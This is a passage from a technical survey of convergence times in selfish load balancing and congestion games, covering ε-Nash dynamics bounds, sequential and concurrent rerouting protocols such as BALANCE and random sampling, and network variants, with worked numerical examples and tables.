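5. R starts at mC or less and cannot fall below 1. After k moves it is below mC·e^(−kε/(αm)), so k can be at most (mα/ε)·ln(mC).

The number of resources does not appear in the bound, and neither does the number of choices, which can be enormous in a network.

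For load balancing, the proof gives a slightly stronger result because the factor α drops out. A moving task leaves the only resource it was using, so the complication in step 1 cannot arise, and any other task could join the new machine at no higher cost than the mover pays. Step 2 then shows that the mover always comes from a machine with the highest cost.

### An upper bound, not a forecast

For 100 equal tasks on identical machines, with cost equal to load and ε = 0.1, we have α = 2, and C = 100 because no machine can have more than 100 tasks. The factor mα/ε is 2,000 and ln(10,000) is about 9.21, so the theorem's upper bound is about 18,400 moves, or 184 per task.

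If all 100 tasks start on one of four machines, the process takes 73 moves. The loads are then 27, 25, 24 and 24, and the best remaining move would reduce the moving task's load by 7.4%.

The gap arises because the proof assumes the smallest possible progress at every step. The first task to leave the full machine cuts its cost from 100 to 1 and lowers R by 99, but the proof counts only the guaranteed 0.05% of 5,050, or about 2.5. The proof also lets R fall to 1, although R cannot go below 1,300 with four machines. Chien and Sinclair point out that the ratio of the highest to the lowest possible potential can replace mC in the logarithm. This reduces the bound to about 2,700, and dropping α as well reduces it to about 1,360.

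When costs are whole numbers, every improving move lowers R by at least 1. R can fall by at most 5,050 − 1,300 = 3,750 here, so there can be at most 3,750 improving moves, which is a tighter bound than the theorem's original figure. If tasks in this game always make their best move, they need at most 100 moves to reach even an exact equilibrium, which follows from a result of Even-Dar and colleagues on moving the heaviest task first.

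The theorem is most useful when costs are large. If the 100 players could have costs of up to 1,000,000, with α and ε as before, the simple argument would give a bound of 100 million moves and the theorem a bound of about 36,800. A sequence of improving moves can be exponentially long only if costs are exponentially large, and the logarithm of such costs is still moderate. Chien and Sinclair build a hard game by adding a constant to the cost of each resource. The shortest path to an exact equilibrium in this game can be exponentially long, but the highest potential is at most three times the lowest, so the ε-Nash dynamics takes at most about 2.2·m/ε moves.

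### Other rules for who goes first

Letting the player with the largest saving move requires comparing the players' savings, so Chien and Sinclair check whether the theorem depends on this rule. Suppose three drivers in a network have the following options.

| Driver | Present cost | Best alternative | Saving | Relative saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 88 | 12 | 12% |
| B | 80 | 62 | 18 | 22.5% |
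| C | 60 | 45 | 15 | 25% |

Driver C goes first if the order is by largest relative saving, B if it is by largest absolute saving, and A if it is by highest cost. The bound of (mα/ε)·ln(mC) moves holds for all three rules.

When the player with the largest absolute saving moves first, any other player j with an ε-move could save more than ε·cⱼ, so the mover also saves more than ε·cⱼ. A player j without an ε-move would not gain enough by copying the mover, which implies that cⱼ is less than α times the mover's cost. In both cases, R falls by at least (ε/α)·cⱼ, including when j is the player with the highest cost. If priority goes instead to the highest-cost player who has an ε-move, anyone with a higher cost than the mover has no ε-move, so the same comparison applies.

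*The complexity of approximate Nash equilibrium in congestion games with negative delays* (Magniez, de Rougemont and colleagues, 2011) extends the theorem to games in which all costs are negative, meaning that resources give rewards that shrink as more players share them. Moves are chosen by the largest absolute saving from the start. The number of moves is then at most of order ((αm² + mn)/ε)·log(mnD), where D is the largest reward. If a game mixes costs and rewards, finding an approximate equilibrium becomes PLS-complete.

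In load balancing with equal tasks that can use every machine, the three rules coincide. Tasks on the machine with the highest cost can save the most in both absolute and relative terms, because no other task would have a lower cost after its best move. The choice of rule can matter if sharing a machine also has advantages. Feldman and Tamir's *Convergence of Best-Response Dynamics in Games with Conflicting Congestion Effects* adds a fixed cost for each machine, which its tasks split equally. If equal tasks make their best moves in an arbitrary order, the number of moves can grow faster than the number of tasks. If the dissatisfied task with the highest cost always moves first, the number of moves is at most about 1.5·m.

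### An adversary chooses the order

Chien and Sinclair also let an adversary choose whose turn it is at each step, under the condition that Awerbuch and colleagues used: every player must get a turn at least once in every T steps. A player whose turn comes makes an ε-move if one is available and otherwise does nothing. The adversary may adapt to everything that has happened so far. In a symmetric game with bounded jumps, the players still reach an ε-Nash equilibrium within

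(m(α + 1)/(ε(1 − ε)))·ln(mC)·T

steps, with the part before T rounded up.

The proof follows the player with the highest cost, H, at the start of an interval of T steps. Before this player gets a turn, other players may leave resources it uses and so reduce its cost to h. The first player to leave each of these resources had a cost at least as high as the resource's cost at the time, and saved more than a fraction ε of the resource's cost by moving. R has therefore fallen by at least ε(H − h) before the high-cost player gets a turn.

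- If the costly player has an ε-move, it lowers R by more than another εh, and the total fall is more than εH.
- If the costly player has no ε-move, every other player's cost must be at least (1 − ε)h/α. Otherwise, the costly player could copy one of them and save more than the fraction ε. So if another player moves during the interval, the move just before or just after this turn lowers R by more than ε(1 − ε)h/α. If nobody moves, the players are already at an ε-Nash equilibrium.

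Since H − h and h cannot both be small, R falls by at least ε(1 − ε)H/(α + 1) in every interval. H is at least R/m, so R again shrinks by at least a fixed fraction, this time once every T steps.

For the 100 tasks with ε = 0.1 and turns in a fixed rotation, T is 100 and the bound is about 3.1 million steps. Each step is one task's turn, and many turns may pass without a move. Suppose the 400 tasks in the example state take turns in a fixed order, with the 110 tasks on the first machine last. The first 290 turns pass without a move because no task on the other machines can save more than 10%. The next five tasks move, and the state is an ε-Nash equilibrium after 295 steps.

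The adversarial version does not include the original theorem as a special case, because when the player with the largest relative saving always moves next, a player with modest savings may wait longer than any fixed T.

### Games without bounded jumps

The theorem still gives a polynomial bound if a few resources violate the jump condition. If k resources violate it and N is the original bound, the ε-Nash dynamics stops after at most N^(2^k) moves. With N = 18,400, the bound is about 340 million for one such resource and about 10¹⁷ for two.

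Suppose the only exceptional resource is a bridge that becomes extremely slow with one more car. When a driver stays on the bridge but changes the rest of their route, drivers who are not on the bridge cannot copy the move without making the bridge extremely slow. Every other move is easy to copy, so it lowers R by the usual fraction, and there can be at most N such moves. Between two of them, only drivers who stay on the bridge move. The bridge's delay is fixed meanwhile, so these drivers are playing a smaller game with bounded jumps, which lasts at most N moves. This gives a bound of about N² moves in total. With more exceptional resources, Chien and Sinclair apply the same idea repeatedly.

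Giannakopoulos drops the symmetry and bounded-jump assumptions but adds random noise to the costs. Each cost lies between 0 and 1, and its probability density is at most φ, so a larger φ allows less noise. From any starting state and with any order of ε-moves, the expected number of moves is at most of order φ·m²·n³/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

The proof starts from the simple bound with c_min in the denominator. The average of 1/c_min can be infinite because a random cost may be very close to 0. But R depends only on the loads and falls with every move, so the number of moves also cannot exceed (m + 1)ⁿ, the number of possible load combinations. Tiny costs are so rare that capping the simple bound at this exponentially large number gives a polynomial average. Exponentially long sequences therefore depend on finely tuned costs.

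### Tolerant and impatient players

When players have their own tolerances, the total number of moves may depend on the smallest tolerance. Chien and Sinclair asked whether players with low tolerances can keep causing those with high tolerances to move.

They prove that the number of steps at which any player with a tolerance of at least ε has an acceptable move is at most

(mα/(ε(1 − ε_max)))·ln(mC),

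rounded up, where ε_max is the largest tolerance. The smaller tolerances of other players do not appear. At each of these steps, a tolerant player could save more than the fraction ε, so whoever actually moves saves at least as large a fraction. The mover's cost is again a substantial share of the highest cost, so R falls by at least a fraction ε(1 − ε_max)/(αm). Many moves by impatient players may lower R by much less, but they happen when every tolerant player is satisfied.

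The factor 1 − ε_max makes the bound weak if any player's tolerance is close to 1, though Chien and Sinclair regard this weakness as an artefact of the proof. The result holds if the player with the largest absolute saving moves first, but it can fail if the player with the highest cost moves first, since that player may have a low tolerance and save very little by moving.

A limit on how often tolerant players move does not limit how long they may have to wait. Chien and Sinclair construct a game in which m players have a tolerance of 0 and need exponentially many moves to reach equilibrium among themselves. One additional player has a positive tolerance and two choices: a private resource with a fixed cost, or all the resources that the others use. Chien and Sinclair set the fixed cost so that switching becomes worthwhile as soon as the others reach equilibrium, and not before. The additional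 player therefore waits exponentially many steps before making its only move.

The table gives upper bounds on three quantities for the same process, assuming 100 players, α = 2, costs up to 1,000,000 and a tolerance of 0.1 for the tolerant players.

| Quantity | Others have tolerance 0.001 | Others have tolerance 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Moves by all players until equilibrium | 4.1 million | 100 million |
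| Steps at which some tolerant player could move | 41,000 | 41,000 |
| Step at which a tolerant player moves for the last time | 4.1 million | 100 million |

The total number of moves matters if every move burdens the system, for example because a job has to restart on its new machine. A customer who dislikes switching suppliers cares about their own moves, and the middle row applies if that customer is tolerant. A tolerant player's choice is only certain to be final once the whole system settles, because the player may still move at the very end.

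### Random clocks instead of a coordinator

Tasks can also move one at a time without anyone assigning turns. *Bounds for the Convergence Rate of Randomized Local Search* (Goldberg, 2004) gives each task its own random clock, with exponentially distributed waiting times of mean 1. When its clock rings, a task picks a machine uniformly at random and moves there if this lowers its cost by any amount. Two clocks almost never ring at the same instant, and Goldberg assumes that loads update immediately, so each task sees the correct loads. A task tests only one machine because the loads might change while it compares many.

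Goldberg counts each ring of a task's clock as an attempt, whether or not the task then moves. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so each of the m tasks is equally likely to make the next attempt. Each attempt is then equivalent to drawing a random task and a random machine. The clocks ring m times per unit of time on average, so the expected time is the expected number of attempts divided by m.

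Suppose the loads are 101, 100, 100 and 99, so one move remains before exact balance. An attempt succeeds if it draws one of the 101 tasks on the first machine, out of 400 tasks in total, and the last of the four machines. The probability of this is about 6.3%, so the last move takes about 16 attempts on average, or 0.04 units of time.

For identical machines and whole-number weights from 1 to w_max, with w_max at most m, Goldberg proves that the expected number of attempts to reach an exact equilibrium is at most of order n²·m·w_max. The expected time is then of order n²·w_max, whatever the number of tasks. For equal tasks, the proof divides the process into three stages according to how far the quadratic potential Φ is above its minimum:

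- Above 2nm, some machine is so overloaded that an attempt lowers Φ by at least m/n² on average. Φ starts at m² or less, so this stage takes at most about n²m attempts.
- Between 2nm and 2n, an attempt succeeds with a probability of order 1/n or more, and each success lowers Φ by at least 2. This again takes on the order of n²m attempts.
- Below 2n, at most n moves remain. Each may have a probability as low as 1/(nm) per attempt, which gives n²m once more.

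Moving tasks in random order avoids much longer sequences of moves. Goldberg considers n machines and n² equal tasks, with 2n tasks on each machine in one half and none in the other. A malicious scheduler can first arrange the loads in a staircase and then send tasks down it one step at a time. This takes on the order of n³ moves, each of which benefits the task that moves. With random clocks, the number of attempts grows more slowly than n³, even counting failed ones.

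When tasks have arbitrary weights, the expected time can depend on the number of tasks, m. Goldberg's example has two machines and pairs of equal tasks, where each pair is three times as heavy as the next. The two heaviest tasks outweigh all the lighter ones, so they must be on different machines before the rest can settle, and the same applies to each lighter pair in turn. A constant fraction of the m/2 pairs need separating, and each separation takes about m attempts on average. The expected number of attempts is therefore of order m², and the expected time grows in proportion to m.

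Berenbrink, Kling and colleagues (2017), in *Tight Load Balancing via Randomized Local Search*, showed that the worst-case expected time for equal tasks is ln n + n²/m, up to a constant factor. Two starting states show why both terms are needed. If all tasks start on one machine, most of them must act at least once. With 400 tasks on four machines, this alone takes about 1.4 units of time, close to ln 4. If only one move remains, as with loads of 101, 100, 100 and 99, the expected wait for a task on the fullest machine to try the emptiest one is about n²/m.

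One unit of time contains m attempts on average, as many as one round of a concurrent protocol in which every task acts once. Berenbrink and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two, because tasks that act in the same round may make moves that would be improvements only if made alone.

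## How many rounds it takes when all tasks may move at once

When all tasks respond to the same loads, moves that would each help alone can be harmful in combination. A concurrent protocol therefore has to limit how many tasks move in a round without slowing them more than necessary.

### Overshooting with two machines

If tasks always move when the machine they pick has a lower load, two machines with loads of 200 and 100 swap loads every round. The rule also unbalances almost equal loads. If the loads are 201 and 199, about half of the 201 tasks pick the other machine and move, so the loads become roughly 100 and 300. Over the next three rounds, the higher load is about 250, 275 and 262. It settles near 267, two thirds of all tasks, and the machines then swap loads every round.

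The rule fails because the number of tasks that move depends on how many are on the fuller machine, when it should depend on the gap between the loads. With loads of 201 and 199, moving one task would balance the machines, but about 100 move.

### Sampling one machine at random

In the protocol of Berenbrink and colleagues, each task on machine i does the following in every round:

1. It picks a machine j uniformly at random from all n machines and looks at its load.
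2. If xⱼ is lower than xᵢ, it moves to machine j with probability 1 − xⱼ/xᵢ.

The simple version of the rule, as just stated, allows neutral moves. The modified version rules them out by requiring xᵢ to be greater than xⱼ + 1. In both versions, a task needs to know only the number of machines, the load of its current machine and the load of the machine it picked.

With loads of 200 and 100, each task on the fuller machine picks the other machine with probability 1/2 and then moves with probability 1/2. On average 50 tasks move, which is the number needed to balance the loads. With loads of 201 and 199, one task moves on average.

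This works for any number of machines. A task on machine i moves to a less loaded machine j with probability (1/n)(1 − xⱼ/xᵢ). Multiplying by the xᵢ tasks on machine i gives an expected flow of

(xᵢ − xⱼ)/n

tasks from i to j. Each machine therefore receives 1/n of the gap from every fuller machine and sends 1/n of the gap to every emptier one. The net change is the average of all loads minus the machine's own load, so in the simple version the expected next load of every machine is exactly m/n, whatever the present loads are.

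In the example state, with loads 110, 100, 100 and 90, the first machine sends an average of 2.5 tasks to each middle machine and 5 to the last one. Each middle machine also sends an average of 2.5 to the last. On average, the first machine therefore loses 10 tasks, the last gains 10, and the middle machines stay at 100. The expected number of moves is 15.

This is also why a task has little to gain by deviating from the protocol. The last machine has only 90 tasks, but if the other tasks follow the protocol, its expected load in the next round is about 100, like that of every other machine. In the modified version, expected loads can differ from the average by up to 1 because tasks ignore gaps of 1.

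### Why the imbalance falls to its square root

Berenbrink and colleagues prove that if n is less than the cube root of m, then for any fixed ε both versions reach an ε-Nash equilibrium in an expected number of rounds of order log log m. The proof tracks the quadratic potential Φ, the sum of squared deviations from the average load.

In the simple version, every machine's expected load after a round equals the average, so the expected potential is the sum of the variances of the loads. A task that moves with probability p adds at most p to the variance of the machine it may leave, and at most p in total to the variances of the machines it may join. The expected potential after a round is therefore at most twice the expected number of moves. In the example state, this bound is 2 × 15 = 30, while the current potential is 200.

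The expected number of moves is at most the sum of all distances from the average load, which is at most √(nΦ) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the modified version, the small shifts in the expected loads add at most n to the potential. For both versions, therefore,

expected next Φ ≤ n + 2√(nΦ).

As long as Φ is above 18n, the right side is at most 3√(nΦ). Dividing both sides by 9n shows that if y = Φ/(9n), the expected next value of y is at most √y. Each square root halves the logarithm of y, so it takes about log₂ log₂ Φ rounds until the expected potential is at most 18n. Since Φ is at most m² at the start, this is of order log log m.

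A gap of more than ε·m/n requires Φ to be at least (εm/2n)². If there are enough tasks, this bound is larger than a potential of order n, so the state passes the gap test and is an ε-Nash equilibrium.

### One million tasks on 50 machines

Let m = 1,000,000, n = 50 and ε = 0.1. The proof's two conditions hold, because m is greater than both n³ = 125,000 and (60/ε)² = 360,000.

Since log₂ log₂ m² is 5.3, the expected potential is at most 18n = 900 after at most 6 rounds, from any starting state. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative random quantity exceeds 40 times its mean with probability at most 1/40, so the potential is then at most 36,000 with probability at least 39/40. A gap of more than ε·m/n = 2,000 tasks would require a potential of at least 1,000,000, so in that case the state is an ε-Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, the same argument applies again from the current state, so the expected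 time is at most 6 × 40/39, or about 6.2 rounds.

If all tasks start on one machine, applying the inequality round by round gives these bounds:

| Round | Upper bound on the expected potential |
|---|---|
| 0 | 980,000,000,000 |
| 1 | 14,000,000 |
| 2 | 53,000 |
| 3 | 3,300 |
| 4 | 860 |

The bound is far below 1,000,000 after two rounds. Huang and Anandkumar, in *FCD*, a paper on load balancing when tasks see loads imperfectly, write the result of Berenbrink and colleagues with ε included, as

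log log m² − log log(ε²m²/n³).

With base-2 logarithms, this is 5.3 − 4.0 = 1.3 rounds for the example. For fixed n and ε, the expression shrinks as m grows, so it does not suggest that more tasks need more time to reach an approximate equilibrium.

One round is nearly always enough here, whatever the starting state. Because the tasks choose independently, each machine's next load is a sum of independent yes-or-no outcomes, and its mean is about 20,000. By the Chernoff bound, a standard estimate for such sums, the probability that any of the 50 loads is more than 1,000 from its mean is less than 1 in 100,000. If none is, no two loads differ by more than about 2,000, and the state is an ε-Nash equilibrium. In general, one round is very likely to be enough if ε²m/n is large compared with log n. For a fixed ε, that condition holds when m > n³ and m is large.

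The log log m rounds in the theorem balance the loads much more closely than a 10% tolerance requires. They reduce the potential to order n, so a typical load differs from the average by at most a few dozen tasks, even if the average is in the millions. The exact equilibrium requires this degree of balance, and the number of rounds needed to reach it does grow with m.

Berenbrink and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of rounds using two machines and an even number m of tasks, all of which start on one machine. If the fuller machine has y tasks too many, y tasks move on average, but the actual number differs from y by about √y, and this difference is the new imbalance. With 1,000,000 tasks, the excess starts at 500,000 and typically falls to about 500, then 22, then 5. Reducing the excess from m/2 to a constant in this way takes on the order of log log m rounds, and the proof shows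 that the process is unlikely to skip many of these steps.

Tasks that move one at a time avoid this delay because each responds to the current loads. In *Tight Load Balancing via Randomized Local Search*, Berenbrink and colleagues point out that the time to reach exact balance seems to depend inherently on m when tasks move simultaneously, but not when they move in sequence.

### The last few moves

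For the modified version, Berenbrink and colleagues bound the expected time to reach an exact Nash equilibrium by order

log log m + n⁴.

The first term covers the fast phase. After that, the potential is of order n, and the inequality with the square root no longer guarantees progress. The proof then uses two weaker facts, that the potential never rises on average and that it changes with probability at least 0.4/n² in every round before equilibrium. This probability bound comes from following just two tasks on the fullest machine, each of which picks the emptiest machine with probability 1/n.

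The potential then behaves like the fortune of a gambler in a game that is at best fair. The gambler starts with at most 720n and plays until the money is gone or reaches a limit B of about 7,200n. The probability of losing everything first, which corresponds to reaching equilibrium, is at least 9/10. The game lasts at most about B² divided by the probability that the potential changes in a round. Since B is proportional to n and this probability to 1/n², the bound is on the order of n⁴ rounds.

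With the proof's constants, this comes to about 8 × 10¹⁴ rounds for 50 machines. The proof doesn't use any tendency of the potential to fall, so the true time may be much shorter. The best lower bound from the same paper is of order max{log log m, n}.

As with imitation, the n in the lower bound comes from the wait for the last move. If one machine has a + 1 tasks, another a − 1 and all others a, each task on the fullest machine picks the emptiest with probability 1/n and then moves with probability 2/(a + 1). The expected number of moves per round is therefore 2/n, so the wait is about n/2 rounds however many tasks there are. For 1,000,000 tasks on 50 machines, that is about 25 rounds. If tasks moved one at a time with random clocks and accepted every improvement, the wait would be about 0.0025 units of time, because each of the 20,001 tasks on the fullest machine would move as soon as it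 picked the emptiest. The low moving probability, which prevents overshooting when gaps are large, makes the last move slow.

Other concurrent protocols narrow the range between n and n⁴. *Distributed Selfish Load Balancing with Weights and Speeds* analyses a protocol for networks. When all machines are neighbours, the protocol sends only about an eighth as many tasks across each load gap. It reaches an approximate equilibrium after order log(m/n) rounds and an exact one after order n² more. The first phase is slower because each round removes only a fixed fraction of the imbalance. *Tight Load Balancing via Randomized Local Search* cites a later protocol that reaches exact balance in expected time of order log m + n·log n.

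### Moves that gain nothing

The ban on neutral moves makes little difference while the gaps are large but is crucial at the end. Berenbrink and colleagues prove that if there are as many tasks as machines and all tasks start on one machine, the simple version, which lacks the ban, takes an expected time exponential in √n to reach the exact equilibrium of one task per machine.

Suppose there are 10,000 tasks and 10,000 machines, and 100 machines are empty while nearly all others have one task. On average, 100 tasks pick an empty machine. Nearly all of them are alone on their machine and gain nothing by moving, but under the rule they move with probability 1 − 0/1 = 1. Because they choose at random, several often pick the same machine, and they fill only about 63 of the 100. The other 37 stay empty and the moves empty nearly 100 more, so the next round starts with roughly 135 empty machines.

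When few machines are empty, their number therefore tends to grow, although an equilibrium has no empty machines. The proof shows that once at least about √n machines are empty, the probability that fewer are empty after the next round is exponentially small in √n.

In the modified version, a task alone on its machine never moves, so only tasks that share a machine try to move to empty machines. Convergence then takes at most on the order of n⁴ rounds.

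The simple version also never settles if the number of machines does not divide the number of tasks. With loads of 101, 101, 100 and 100, tasks on the fuller machines keep making neutral moves. Several of them may move to the same machine at once, which can take the system out of an exact equilibrium.

### When tasks know the average load

Even-Dar and Mansour obtain a much better bound by giving tasks more information. In their BALANCE policy, each task knows the average load m/n, which they assume to be a whole number, and the loads of all machines below that average. Tasks on machines at or below the average stay. A task on a machine with a higher load x stays with probability (m/n)/x and otherwise moves to a machine below the average, chosen with probability proportional to how far its load is below the average.

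In the example state, each task on the first machine leaves with probability 1/11 and goes to the last machine. On average 10 tasks move, compared with 15 under random sampling, because no task detours through the middle machines.

The expected time to reach an exact equilibrium is of order log log m + log n. The imbalance again falls to about its square root in every round, which gives the log log m. The final phase differs because no task leaves or joins a machine once it reaches the average load. A machine that is d tasks away from the average reaches it exactly in the next round with probability of order 1/√d. Once the deviations are small, each machine therefore has a reasonable chance of reaching the average in every round, and the last of the n machines does so after order log n rounds.

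With random sampling, a machine whose load is already average keeps exchanging tasks with the others. In the example state, each middle machine receives 2.5 tasks and loses 2.5 on average, and the probability that it still has exactly 100 tasks after the round is less than 20%. Perfect balance therefore requires all machines to happen to reach the average load at the same time.

Knowing which machines are underloaded helps just as much when there are as many tasks as machines. Even-Dar and Mansour analyse a rule for this case in which a task that shares a machine with d others leaves with probability d/(d + 1) and moves to a random machine among those that don't have exactly one task. This takes order log n rounds. If one machine has two tasks, one has none and the rest have one each, a task that leaves has only a few machines to choose from. Under the modified protocol, a task samples from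 all n machines and finds the empty one with probability 1/n, so this single move takes order n rounds.

| Protocol | Loads a task must know | Rounds to an approximate equilibrium, if m is large | Rounds to an exact equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, neutral moves allowed | Its own and one other | log log m | At least exponential in √n if m = n |
| Random sampling, no neutral moves | Its own and one other | log log m | log log m + n⁴ |
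| Random sampling with fewer moves | Its own and one other | log(m/n) | log(m/n) + n² |
| BALANCE | Its own, the average and all below it | log log m + log n | log log m + log n |

All entries omit constant factors, and all except the exponential one are upper bounds on expected times. For BALANCE, the bound for approximate equilibria is the one for exact equilibria.

### Policies that no task wants to leave

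A protocol for selfish tasks should give them no reason to break its rules. Even-Dar and Mansour call a policy a Nash rerouting policy if, in every round, no task can lower its expected load after the round by choosing differently while the others follow the policy. This is an equilibrium of the choices within one round, and the loads can still be far from balanced when it holds.

BALANCE just misses this standard. Suppose one machine has 400 tasks and another has 200, so each task on the fuller machine leaves with probability 1/4. For any task on the fuller machine, an average of 299.25 of the other 399 tasks stay and 99.75 leave, which brings the other machine to 299.75. The task is therefore better off staying for certain. If tasks instead leave with probability 99.5/399, about 24.9%, the expected number of other tasks is 299.5 on both machines, and no task gains by deviating.

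Berenbrink and colleagues describe the simple version of their protocol as a Nash rerouting policy because it gives every machine the same expected load. For two machines, however, it has the same moving probabilities as BALANCE, so Even-Dar and Mansour's example, in which a task gains by deviating, applies to it too. The gain in that example is half a unit on a load of about 300, and Even-Dar and Mansour prove that no task can gain more than 1 by deviating from BALANCE.

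For every assignment of equal tasks, there is a Nash rerouting policy in which tasks move only from machines above the average to machines below it. Even-Dar and Mansour prove this with a fixed-point theorem, much like the proof that every finite game has an equilibrium in randomized choices. Such policies also take an expected time of order log log m + log n to reach an exact equilibrium. But the algorithm for finding one tries all combinations of machines that tasks might move to, and its running time is of order 2^(n²), or about 10³⁰ steps for 10 machines. BALANCE needs only a few divisions, which seems to justify using it even though a task could gain one unit by disobeying.

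The fast convergence depends on tasks having equal weight. Even-Dar and Mansour construct a case with two machines and √m classes of √m tasks each, where each task is vastly heavier than those in the next lighter class. Until a class splits evenly between the machines, all lighter tasks move together to whichever machine has less load. With high probability, every Nash rerouting policy then needs at least order √m rounds.

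### Expected time and high probability

Most of these bounds are on the expected time, so they leave open how often a run takes much longer. Even-Dar and Mansour also give a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ and is of order log log m + log(n/δ), ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. Making δ a thousand times smaller therefore adds only a modest number of rounds to the bound.

A bound on the expected time can give a similar guarantee if it holds from every starting state. In the example with 1,000,000 tasks, each block of 6 rounds fails to produce an ε-Nash equilibrium with probability at most 1/40, whatever happened before, so three blocks in a row fail with probability at most 1/64,000.

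For tasks that move one at a time with random clocks, Berenbrink and colleagues also prove a bound that holds with high probability, meaning that the probability of failure is at most a negative power of n. This guarantee is strong for thousands of machines but weak for four. The bound is the same as their bound on the average time, except that (n²/m)·log n replaces n²/m. The extra factor of log n comes from the wait for the last move, which is sometimes several times its average. It doesn't change the order of the bound if there are at least n² tasks.

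### First arrival and staying

The time in these theorems is a hitting time. The modified protocol allows no moves at an exact equilibrium, so tasks never leave one.

Tasks can leave an approximate equilibrium after reaching it. Suppose 20 tasks share two machines, with loads of 11 and 9, and ε is 0.1. The best move cuts a task's load from 11 to 10, or by 9.1%, so this is an ε-Nash equilibrium. But the protocol doesn't depend on ε, and each task on the fuller machine still moves with probability 1/11. The probability that three or more tasks move in the next round is about 7%. If three do, the loads become 8 and 12, and a task on the fuller machine could cut its load by 25%, so the tasks are no longer in an ε-Nash equilibrium.

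In large systems, the tasks are very unlikely to leave an approximate equilibrium once they reach one. For the modified version, Berenbrink and colleagues prove that the expected potential never rises from one round to the next, whatever the current state. They use this to bound the time to an exact equilibrium, but it also bounds the probability of leaving an approximate one. If a nonnegative quantity never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches a level A is at most its current expected value divided by A. In the example with 1,000,000 tasks, the expected potential is at most 900 within 6 rounds, and the tasks can be outside an ε-Nash equilibrium only if the potential is at least 1,000,000. The probability that they are ever outside one from then on is therefore at most 0.09%.

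The same reasoning applies with the constants of the original proof, so with probability 39/40 the system both reaches an ε-Nash equilibrium within ⌈log₂ log₂ m²⌉ rounds and remains in one from then on. This is stronger than the guarantee for imitation, which limits the total number of bad rounds but not when they occur.

Tasks can keep moving while the system remains in an approximate equilibrium. With loads of 20,100 and 19,900 on two machines, about 100 tasks move in the next round even though none can save more than 1%. If every move uses resources, a protocol should also reduce the number of moves over time.

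Huang and Anandkumar design a protocol for a harder setting, in which a task can measure a machine's load only by moving there. In each round, a task tries a random machine with some probability, then decides whether to go back based on the loads it measured on the two machines. The probability of trying a machine falls over time in proportion to t^(−β), with β between 0.5 and 1, so tasks eventually settle. If it fell too fast, they might settle before the loads were balanced.

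For m greater than n², the expected time until no two loads differ by more than ε·m/n is at most

n·log(4n²/ε²) + (n/2)^(1/β)

rounds, or a second expression if that is larger, which accounts for errors in the measured loads and is negligible when m is much larger than n. For 50 machines and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 700 rounds with β = 1 and 1,300 with β = 0.5. In their simulations, the time grew linearly with the number of machines and hardly changed with the number of tasks.

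Huang and Anandkumar also let tasks arrive and depart during balancing. Their bound then has one more term, which is again small when m is large, provided that the number of tasks stays close to its initial value. The permitted drift shrinks over time because tasks try other machines less often and so respond more slowly to new imbalances. The protocol of Berenbrink and colleagues keeps the same moving probabilities throughout, so it would rebalance the loads as quickly after a late wave of arrivals as at the start.

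## Networks, machine speeds and task weights: how many tasks the guarantees need

The concurrent protocols described so far let a task pick any machine. In the network model of Berenbrink and colleagues, a task can see and move to only the machines directly linked to its own, so an equilibrium means only that no task can gain by moving to a neighbouring machine.

### The protocol and its damping factor

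The rule that balances a complete network in one round on average can fail in a sparser one. Suppose an even number of machines form a ring, with loads alternating between 200 and 100. Each task on machine i picks one of its two neighbours, j, at random and moves there with probability 1 − xⱼ/xᵢ if j's load xⱼ is lower than i's load xᵢ. Each machine with 200 tasks then sends about 50 to each neighbour, and each machine with 100 receives about 50 from each side, so the loads roughly swap. They swap back in the next round.

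The protocol of Berenbrink and colleagues moves fewer tasks. In each round, every task on machine i does the following:

1. It picks a neighbouring machine j uniformly at random.
2. It stays if moving there alone would not lower its load.
3. Otherwise it moves with probability

(dᵢ/max(dᵢ, dⱼ)) · (ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ)/(α·(1/sᵢ + 1/sⱼ)·Wᵢ).

Here ℓᵢ is the load of machine i, Wᵢ its number of tasks, sᵢ its speed and dᵢ its number of neighbours. The damping factor α is four times the highest speed, s_max. On identical machines with equally many neighbours, the probability is one eighth of 1 − xⱼ/xᵢ. In the ring example, the gap between neighbours then shrinks on average from 100 to 75 in one round instead of reversing.

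The fraction with dᵢ and dⱼ keeps machines with many neighbours from being overloaded. Suppose 100 machines with 200 tasks each are linked only to the same hub, which has 100 tasks. Without the fraction, about 12.5 tasks would move from each machine, so 1,250 would arrive at the hub at once. The fraction reduces that total to about 12.5.

The size of α follows from a calculation about a single link. On identical machines, let g be the gap between two neighbouring loads. For each task expected to cross the link, the quadratic potential Φ falls on average by at least

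(2 − 2/α)·g − 2.

A task that moved alone would lower Φ by 2g − 2, and the term 2g/α allows for the other tasks that arrive and leave in the same round. At the smallest gap that offers an improving move, g = 2, the first quantity exceeds the second only if α is above 2. For identical machines, Berenbrink and colleagues therefore also use α = 3. With different whole-number speeds, a move may gain as little as 1/(sᵢsⱼ), and the same calculation requires α to be above sᵢ + 1, so α has to grow with the highest speed.

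Damping limits each task's probability of moving to 1/(4·s_max) per round. If the fastest machine has speed 100, even a task that could cut its load by 99% waits at least 400 rounds on average. Berenbrink and colleagues conclude that their protocol's convergence time must grow with s_max.

On a complete network, damping the moving probabilities seems to be needed more for the proof than for the process itself. Hajirasouliha (2007), in *Convergence to Nash Equilibria in Distributed and Selfish Reallocation Processes*, divided the moving probabilities of the complete-network protocol by 8. The damped version was slower than the original in experiments, but it can be proved to reduce the potential by a fixed fraction in every round, even close to equilibrium. The proof for the original relies on a much weaker argument there. The proven time for the damped version to reach an exact equilibrium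 is of order log m + n·log n. Running the original rule for the first 2·log log m rounds and the damped one afterwards reduces this bound to log log m + n·log n.

### Neighbours can agree while the network stays unbalanced

Suppose 100 identical machines are arranged in a row, with loads 51, 52, 53 and so on up to 150, and tasks can move only to neighbouring machines. Neighbouring loads differ by 1, so no task gains by moving, and the state is an exact equilibrium. But the last machine has almost three times the load of the first, and a task there could cut the load it experiences by 65% if it could move directly to the first machine.

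In any exact equilibrium on identical machines, each step through the network changes the load by at most 1. The loads of any two machines therefore differ by at most the network's diameter, the number of steps between the two machines furthest apart. The diameter is 99 for the row of 100 machines and 10 for a hypercube of 1,024 machines, where each machine has 10 neighbours.

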